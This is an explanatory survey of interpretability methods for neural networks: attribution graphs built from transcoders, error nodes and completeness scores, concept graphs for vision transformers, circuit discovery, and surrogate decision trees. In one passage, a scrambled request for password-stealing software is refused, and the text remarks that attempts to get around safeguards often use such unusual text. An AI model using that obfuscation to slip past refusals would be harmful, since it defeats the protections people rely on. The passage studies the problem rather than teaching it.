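The researchers then add error nodes, which make up the difference between each MLP's output and the sum of its active features. If one number in the output is 5.0 and the active features add up to 4.3, the error node adds the missing 0.7 as a constant. With these nodes added for every MLP at every position, the local replacement model exactly matches the original network's activations and outputs on the Dallas prompt. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the error.

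The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. A feature that is active on two words gets two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σₗ dₛ(l)ᵀ J(l) eₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ(l) is the decoder vector with which it contributes to layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix J(l) adds up every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It does not include routes through other features, which appear in the graph as paths of several edges. A single backward pass through the network, like the one used to compute a gradient, gives all the edges into one target.

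Since everything between features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and 0.3 from error nodes. Its value is then 3.5, and the 9% that comes from error nodes is unexplained. The edges of the Visual Concept Connectome do not add up to a value in this way.

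Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers paths of two edges, A³ those of three, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. If Texas accounts for 0.5 of "say Austin", and "say Austin" accounts for 0.6 of the output, this path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from Texas to the output would raise Texas's total influence to 0.4. The algorithm keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the pruned graph. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Because of the absolute values,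 the algorithm would keep a node that strongly opposed "Austin" as readily as one that strongly supported it.

The last step is manual. The researchers label each remaining feature after looking at texts that activate it and at the tokens it makes more likely. They then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In another prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the answer, which was an acronym. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Because the researchers choose the labels and groups, the simplified diagrams that people usually see are partly their own work.

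In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and both lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut alongside this two-step path, so the model seems to use both reasoning and memory.

The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the original model by changing the activations of each group of features. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt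 and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step for Texas. The example may not be typical, because Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One reason these graphs fail is that they treat the attention pattern as fixed. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph led from the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. It didn't show why the model looked back at that word, which is the step that needs explaining. In simpler transformers, certain attention heads do this by finding the word that followed the previous "Aunt".

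### Edges that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the transcoder's weights are the same for all prompts. One can therefore calculate how strongly one feature would contribute to another without running the network. The calculation leaves out the attention heads, so that J(l) disappears from the earlier formula:

w(s→t) = ⟨Σₗ dₛ(l), eₜ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results.

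Many of these weights are misleading. All the features share one residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that makes a language model name a game, several of the largest weights came from features with no obvious connection to games. Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is:

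w′(s→t) = w(s→t) · 𝔼[aₛaₜ] / 𝔼[aₜ]

This brought many more sensible connections to the top of the list, but some very small weights also rose to the top because their two features were often active together. The correction also hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and their edge disappears.

The results are clearer when the graph includes only features that are active on a narrow task. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to one of the numbers, for example when it ends in 6. These contribute to features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, which then contribute to features for sums ending in 5.

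The middle step is necessary because a feature applies its threshold to a sum of its inputs. Suppose a feature receives p(x) from the first number and q(y) from the second, and is active when p(x) + q(y) exceeds a threshold θ. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] > 2θ

The same four terms also make up [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)], so at least one of these brackets must exceed θ. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers alone.

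### Global and instance graphs for images

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) applied cross-layer transcoders to three vision transformers: CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINO, trained on unlabelled images; and an ordinary classifier, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. For each network, they built a global graph from the transcoder's weights and an instance graph from a single image.

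The global graph starts from the same weight w(s→t). Suppose a "webbed feet" feature contributes (0.7, 0.1) to one layer and (0.3, 0.4) to the next, so that its decoder vectors add up to (1, 0.5). If a "water bird" feature in a later layer has the encoder vector (0.8, 0.2), then

w = 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

Chen and colleagues deal with interference by multiplying this weight by the share of inputs on which both features are active:

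ŵ(s→t) = P(aₛ > 0 and aₜ > 0) · w(s→t)

If the two features are active together on 10% of inputs, the edge's final weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Another pair might have a higher raw weight of 2 but be active together on only 1% of inputs, which gives a lower final weight of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

The complete graph is too large to read, so the researchers extract part of it for each class. They find the last-layer features that are most active on images of the class, add the few earlier features with the strongest edges to them, and repeat this until they find no more. As a test, they switched off the ten most important features in these graphs, which reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones.

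The value of ŵ depends on the image collection because it uses the share of inputs with both features active. Chen and colleagues' description of the global graph as independent of the input is therefore true only of w. The same network would get a stronger ŵ edge between "gull" and "water" if the collection had more photographs of gulls at sea. Like the correction for language models, this one can also miss inhibition. If a "forest" feature reliably suppressed "water bird", the two would never be active together, and the graph would show no edge between them.

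The researchers use the same two quantities to look for spurious correlations. They select features that have a large weight to a class but are rarely active on images of it. In the ImageNet transformer, this identified "bird feeder" for hummingbirds and "graffiti" for freight cars, which an earlier study had also found. They treat features with a large weight that are often active on the class as causal. But most photos of gulls have water in the background, so if a network relied on water to recognise gulls, its "water" feature would have a large weight and often be active, and the method would label it causal. The researchers combined three image collections, but this reduces the problem only if at least one of them contains many gulls away from water.

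For the instance graph, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

that is, the source's activation times the rate at which the target's activation would change with it. An image can have 196 patches, with a node for each active feature in each of them, so the researchers add up the edges over all patches and keep one node per feature. They then prune the graph much as Ameisen and her co-authors do. In the graph for a photograph of a school bus, early features for colours and textures led to wheels and windows, and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

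Adding up the patches makes the graph readable but discards positions, which are central to the explanatory graph. The summed graph can show that wheels contributed to "school bus", but not that they were below the windows. The original activations still contain this information, and the researchers use them to mark where each feature is active in the image. As in the language models, the transcoders replace only the MLPs, so the graphs reflect attention only indirectly.

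### Graphs of heads and MLPs

One can avoid transcoders by using the network's own components as nodes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one through the residual stream. The paper's method, Vi-CD, searches for a circuit, a small set of edges that is enough for the network to recognise a class.

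It needs two versions of each photograph. One is the original, and in the other an image generator has replaced the object, say a zebra, with plausible background. The method runs the network on both. For each component v, it then mixes the contributions from earlier components u:

input(v) = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ · rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · rᵤ(x̃) ]

Here rᵤ(x) is the output of u on the original photograph, rᵤ(x̃) is its output on the version without the zebra, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Edges outside the circuit therefore carry a realistic signal from the version without the zebra.

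Suppose three components contribute 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to v on the original, and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 on the altered version. With all three edges in the circuit, the input to v is 3.5. Removing the third edge changes nothing, and removing the second as well lowers the input only to 3.3. Removing the first would lower it by a further 1.5. Vi-CD tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the score for "zebra", relative to other classes, hardly changes.

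Testing every edge between every pair of heads would take too long. Żukowska and colleagues therefore give all the heads in a layer one shared input node, while keeping their outputs separate. The circuit can show which earlier components matter to a layer's attention, but not which heads in that layer use them.

This kind of graph includes the attention heads, which transcoder graphs treat as fixed or reflect only indirectly. The method also selects each edge by intervening on it, whereas edges in the other graphs come from derivatives or weights and need a separate test. Żukowska and colleagues argue that most earlier work on vision models, including the Visual Concept Connectome, identifies relevant units or features but not the connections between components. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because the Connectome does have weighted edges between concepts, although they do not follow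 the network's wiring.

The disadvantage is that the nodes have no human-readable meaning. An edge from the third head in layer 5 to the MLP in layer 8 may be essential for recognising zebras, but the graph does not show whether it carries information about stripes, legs or grass. Ameisen et al. chose smaller building blocks because whole heads and MLPs play many unrelated roles. A circuit of heads and MLPs is still useful for changing a model's behaviour. Żukowska et al. found circuits that make CLIP vulnerable to misleading text pasted onto an image, and reduced the effect by weakening the signal along the circuits' edges.

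### A semantic graph and a surrogate model at once

Vi-CD and the Visual Concept Connectome describe activations of the original network, whereas a graph based on transcoders describes a second model trained to imitate the original. This makes it both a semantic graph and a surrogate model. Such a surrogate is complex, with up to 30 million features, and a person can read it only one pruned graph at a time. It also has to imitate more than most surrogates do, because a transcoder has to match the output of every MLP, whereas a decision tree fitted to a bird classifier needs to match only the final answers.

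This extra constraint makes it harder, but not impossible, for the replacement to reach the right answers by different means. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, and that the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs.

The error nodes make fidelity especially uninformative, because they are set to whatever values make the local replacement model agree with the network on one prompt. The agreement is perfect even if the transcoder is poor. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which touches the curve at one point and may depart from it elsewhere. Testing whether the graph describes the network's computation requires changing something, as in the Texas and California example, and checking whether the two models still agree.

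## How much of the network does a concept graph capture?

Lindsey and colleagues informally judged that their own attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. They add that even the successful graphs show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. More exact measures range from about half to nine tenths because each measures something different.

### Reconstruction error and agreement of outputs

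A transcoder's reconstruction error is the part of an MLP's output that its features fail to reproduce. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measure it as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = 𝔼‖y − ŷ‖² / 𝔼‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the MLP's output on a token, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it, and ȳ is the average output over all tokens. Suppose an MLP outputs one number per token. On four tokens it gives 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the transcoder gives 2, 3, 5 and 6. The transcoder's squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances of the MLP's outputs from their average of 4 add up to 20, so the error is 2/20, or 10%. A transcoder that always gave the average would have an error of 100%.

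The largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained had an error of about 11.5% for their 18-layer test network and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best transcoder in Zhuo and colleagues' comparison had an average error of 27.1% across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model. Error varied widely between layers. In a transcoder with ten active features in every layer, it was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Middle layers tend to contain the more abstract features, so the transcoder was least accurate in the part of the network that is hardest to understand by other means.

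Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a transcoder lowers the error by about 11%. If that trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, halving the error would take about 75 times as many features.

A second measure is how often these errors change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model chose the same next token as their test network about half the time. They used only prompts that the test network completed correctly with a confidence below 80%, which leaves out the easy words, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. But this result is for the test network, and the transcoder for Haiku has a larger reconstruction error.

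Comparing only the top answers ignores how the other probabilities change. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all of them:

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p is a token's probability in the original network and q is its probability in the replacement. If the original gives "Austin" 0.8 and "Houston" 0.2, a replacement that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.09. One that gives them 0.4 and 0.6 has a divergence of 0.33. Identical probabilities give 0.

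### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores that describe the graph itself, which neither of these measures does. The scores compare the influence of features with that of error nodes. Both start from the matrix the researchers use for pruning, in which the weights of the edges into each node add up to 1. The matrix B contains the total influence of every node on every other.

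The replacement score is the share of influence on the output t that comes from the tokens of the prompt. All the rest comes from error nodes:

replacement = Σₑ B(t, e), for every token e in the prompt

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node v, let f(v) be the share of its input that does not come from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

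completeness = Σᵥ B(t, v) · f(v) / Σᵥ B(t, v)

The output itself counts as a node with weight 1.

Suppose "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas feature, 30% from a "say a capital" feature and 10% from an error node. The Texas feature gets 70% of its input from the word "Dallas", and the "say a capital" feature gets 80% from the word "capital". Error nodes supply the remainder in both cases. Then

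replacement = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.82

The gap between the scores grows with path length. If error nodes supply a tenth of every node's input, completeness is 0.90 for paths of any length, but after five steps only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the prompt.

Zhuo and colleagues' results look similar. They compared four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. One uses JumpReLU, like the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other three use versions of TopK, which keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The per-layer version keeps the same number of features in every layer, and the cross-layer version keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. The batch version also shares its limit on the number of features among many tokens during training.

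| Design | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer batch TopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-layer TopK, the researchers' own design, performs slightly better than the other three. In all four, roughly 40% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

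JumpReLU has the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. The measures also diverge in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations. It describes a transcoder variant that lowered the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. Training the replacement further to match the network's outputs lowered the KL divergence but did not improve the replacement score either.

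A graph can have a high score and still be unreadable. If every unit of every MLP were a feature, there would be no errors and the replacement score would be 1, but the graph would be far too large to read. The scores are therefore informative only alongside the number of active features.

The pruned graphs that people look at also score lower, because the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, the completeness of Ameisen and colleagues' graph fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. They chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, because these leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem".

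### Removing concepts from a vision transformer

Another way to measure what a graph captures is to remove everything outside it and see whether the network still gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues did this with their instance graphs for vision transformers. They "remove" a feature by fixing its activation at its average over many images, so that it carries no information about the image at hand. Faithfulness is then

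faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

where m is the score for a class. In m(G) all the features keep their real activations, in m(C) only those in the graph do, and in m(∅) none do. If the "gull" score is 10 with all the features, 8 with only the graph's and 2 with none, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. The ratio is not strictly a share. Removing features that count against "gull" can push it above 1.

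Chen and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the graph's features and keeping the rest. They call this measure completeness, and lower is better. It is unrelated to the completeness score for language models. If the gull score were still 4 without the graph's features, completeness would be 0.25. On CLIP, graphs built from transcoders did better than those built from sparse autoencoders by an average of 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness.

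The global graphs were tested on 50 ImageNet classes by removing the ten concepts with the highest weights for each class and measuring the network's accuracy.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the highest raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten most often active together with the class's concepts | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
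| Ten with the highest combined weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Removing random concepts is a weak comparison because most concepts are inactive on any given image, so removing them changes little. The concepts in the fourth row are a better comparison because they are often active on images of the class. Removing them did much less damage than removing the concepts with the highest combined weight, which is the raw weight multiplied by the frequency of joint activation. The transcoder weights therefore add information about what the network uses.

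The evidence is strongest for CLIP, which lost 38 percentage points of accuracy, and weakest for DINO, which lost 14. Random removals changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points and raised it for CLIP, so smaller differences in the table may not mean much. Like Horta and colleagues' removal of units, the experiment tested the graph's nodes but not its edges, so a graph with the right concepts and the wrong connections could have passed.

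### Features that match single units

Researchers use transcoders because they regard the neurons of an MLP as too polysemantic to serve as nodes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of those neurons. They call these neuron features.

A feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity of more than about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same unit. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they made up between 6% and 37% of all features, depending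 on the size of the model, but 58% to 83% of feature activations, because they are active much more often than other features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked which features respond to changes in input as the original layer does. They compared Jacobians, which are tables of how fast each of a layer's outputs would change if each input rose slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features, which copy units, reached about 0.3 on their own, while the other features reached about 0.05. Almost all of this modest agreement therefore came from the neuron features.

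The other features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features had a match in the second run, compared with about 9% of the rest. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. The number of matching features rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, so most of the extra features were specific to one run.

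Another experiment initialised the transcoder with weights from the MLP's units instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a unit rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same training loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore fit a layer equally well with largely different features, so a good fit cannot show which features the network uses.

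The remaining features may still be useful, because the Jacobian describes the response to very small changes. A feature that contributes little to it might matter when activations change a lot. Features can also differ between training runs without being wrong. One run might produce a feature for "blue feathers" and another might produce separate features for blue wings and blue breasts. Some of this instability may be specific to TopK, since Shabalin and Piotrowski report that JumpReLU transcoders had a substantial number of matching features that were not neuron features.

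Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately than units do, and they capture much more specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best unit almost never did. For a prompt that required translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three polysemantic units, which the transcoder combined into a clean feature for red.

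Units preserved the network's answers better than transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active units in each layer and trained a small correction for the layer's output. This replacement had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, despite a much higher reconstruction error, so some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on the output. At their strongest activations, the units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over the full range of activations they were noticeably harder.

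These results concern transcoders that each replace one layer. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder, and the evidence for that kind is preliminary. In two small models, features that wrote more to later layers resembled units less. This is consistent with the concern that cross-layer features take shortcuts that the network doesn't, as with the missing exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

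### What the scores do not count

A graph can score very well and still leave out the step that needs explaining, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following the letter B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer by directing attention to option B. The researchers found three "correct answer" features by hand and confirmed with interventions that they were important, but could not work out the whole mechanism. The replacement and completeness scores do not reflect this gap, since only error nodes lower them.

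Tools that trace attention are beginning to appear, including one from the research group OpenMOSS that is now available on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. Attention is hard to trace because it depends on pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it, so the number of possible causes grows with the square of the number of features.

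The scores take error nodes into account, but an average does not show where they occur. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders work worst on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text.

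A graph of active features leaves out inactive ones. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When Haiku invents facts about an unfamiliar person, the explanation may be that something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features, which the graph therefore omits. The researchers got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and including any feature that was active for either. Researchers must already suspect the right mechanism to choose such a pair.

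### Naming and grouping the nodes

Even a complete graph would consist of numbered features, which people can mislabel. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every label against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "sums ending in 5" when it was for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They point out that mistakes must be more common for vaguer subjects such as harmful requests, where no such check exists.

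Grouping is necessary because features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A node labelled "say during" therefore has to combine several features, which differ from prompt to prompt. Larger transcoders made the problem worse because their features were even more specific.

The method in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* replaces some of this manual work. It runs prompts that vary one concept at a time, groups features that respond similarly, and derives names from the responses. On two graphs about capital cities, the selected groups had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness of 0.83. They also did better on the paper's measures of interpretability than groups formed by comparing the features' vectors. This is a small test, and the replacement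 and completeness scores measure how much influence the selected features carry, not whether their names are right. Ameisen and colleagues used automatic labels as a starting point but generally found human ones more reliable.

### Interventions and replications

Defenders of these graphs can reply that a graph only supplies hypotheses, which researchers then test in the original network. Besides case studies such as Texas and California, Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72.

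That is reasonably good agreement, but part of it results from the method. The interventions also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a change to one feature affects the next almost exactly as the graph predicts. Only the indirect effects further along properly test the graph's predictions. After a change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the agreement became much worse over several layers. In many experiments, the researchers also had to push features to negative values because switching them off changed the answer too little.

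Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's answer as the best validation, because these effects are easy to interpret and the built-in agreement does not affect them. For example, Haiku normally answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit has its own path, but it was not accurate enough to predict the result.

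Other groups have obtained similar graphs. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* released software for building them on open models, and EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2 2B, for example, also activates Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", alongside a direct shortcut. The replications ran into the original problems too, and their graphs often had too many error nodes to follow the important paths.

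Replication shows that the method works for other groups, but they may share its mistakes. Comparing its findings with mechanisms that researchers found in other ways is more informative, and so far the results are mixed. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examined how GPT-2, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Its transcoder found sensible features, but they were active on a narrower range of numbers than the components in an earlier study of the same task, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help the model choose a larger number.

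An earlier study traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 units in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these units, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Attribution graphs show only separate features for combinations of digits, not the helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up such geometric structures because their training does not reward preserving them.

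## How is a simple model fitted to a trained network?

Unlike a transcoder, most surrogate models have to match only the network's final answers, so they can be small enough to read in full. Fitting one takes three steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the training photographs or altered copies of a single photograph.
2. Run the network on these inputs and record its answers.
3. Fit a readable model to the recorded answers instead of the correct ones.

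*ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, includes a version of this procedure in five lines of Python. The code trains a network, records the classes it predicts for the training data, and fits a decision tree of depth three to those predictions. The only difference from training an ordinary decision tree is that the labels are the network's predictions rather than the true classes. A good surrogate must therefore reproduce the network's mistakes, such as classifying terns as gulls.

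### Fidelity against simplicity

A surrogate with thousands of rules might match the network closely, but nobody could read it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the compromise as

min L(g, h) + λR(g), for g in G

Here h is the network, g is the surrogate, and G is the family of readable models, such as decision trees, from which g is chosen. L measures how much g and h disagree, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised.

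Suppose one tree has 4 leaves and disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs, while another has 20 leaves and disagrees on 5%. Each tree's score is its disagreement rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and the tree with the lower score is chosen. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, the small tree scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and the large one 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the small tree is chosen. With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, the scores are 0.104 and 0.07, so the large tree is chosen. The right penalty depends on how large a tree the reader can understand.

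When the network outputs a number instead of a class, researchers usually report fidelity as R². This is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained, the measure Zhuo and colleagues used for transcoders. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the network's average output scores 0. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses the R² of a linear surrogate to measure how close to linear a network's behaviour is.

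All these figures depend on the inputs chosen in the first step. Inputs from the whole task give a global surrogate, and altered copies of one photograph give a local one.

### TREPAN

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because every split divides the examples. If 800 training examples divide evenly each time, only 50 remain after four splits. A surrogate doesn't have this problem, since the network can label as many new examples as anyone cares to make up. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built this idea into an algorithm called TREPAN:

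1. Label the training examples with the network's answers and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf.
3. Generate new examples that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with, and label them with the network.
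4. Choose the condition that best separates the classes, and split the leaf.
5. Repeat from step 2, leaving alone any leaf that almost certainly contains a single class, until the tree has 15 splits.

The formula in step 2 gives the highest value to the leaf where a split could improve the tree most. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them has a value of 0.02. One that receives only 10% of inputs but matches the network on 60% of them has a value of 0.04, so TREPAN splits it first.

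A split can also combine several conditions in an "m-of-n" rule, such as "at least two of webbed feet, hooked bill and grey back". TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as they improve the split.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on labels | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
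| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees in the third column come from C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on every task and had fewer splits. The difference in splits was most striking for protein-coding DNA, where TREPAN's trees averaged 10 and C4.5's averaged 155. On the promoter task, TREPAN's accuracy was only 3 points below the network's, but the two disagreed on one example in seven, so a surrogate can evidently do a task about as well as the network without giving the same answers.

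These networks had at most 40 hidden units and the tasks at most 64 features, so the results don't show that 15 splits would be enough for a modern network. Another weakness is that TREPAN makes up examples by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which can produce a bird with webbed feet and a woodpecker's bill. So some splits may describe how the network treats birds that do not exist.

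### A soft decision tree

A tree that splits on single features suits medical records better than photographs, where one pixel means very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore gave each split a filter that covers the whole image. An image x takes the right-hand branch at split i with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where wᵢ is the filter, bᵢ is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed list Q of class probabilities, and the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities along its path. An image that goes right with probability 0.9 and then left with probability 0.8 reaches that leaf with probability 0.72.

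Because the branches are probabilities, the whole tree has a gradient, and gradient descent can adjust all the filters and leaves together. Training minimises the mismatch between each leaf and a target T, weighted by the probability P of reaching the leaf:

−Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ

Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree to match a mixture of the correct label and the network's own probabilities. For a badly written 3, the label is just "3", but the network might also give some probability to "8", so the tree can learn that the two digits look alike. They also had to penalise splits that sent nearly every image down the same branch, because training otherwise got stuck on them.

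| Task | Network | Tree fitted with the network's help | Tree trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Outcome of Connect 4 games | – | 80.60% | 78.63% |
| Printed letters, from measurements | 95.9% | 81.0% | 78.0% |

The figures are accuracies on test data, and the letter result used several networks together. The network's help closed about half the accuracy gap between the digit tree and its network, but only a sixth of the gap for letters. Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the trees agree with the networks, but the accuracies limit the possible range. The digit tree must agree with its network on 96.0% to 97.6% of the digits. The letter tree can agree with its networks on at most 85.1% of the letters, so it is a poor guide to what they do.

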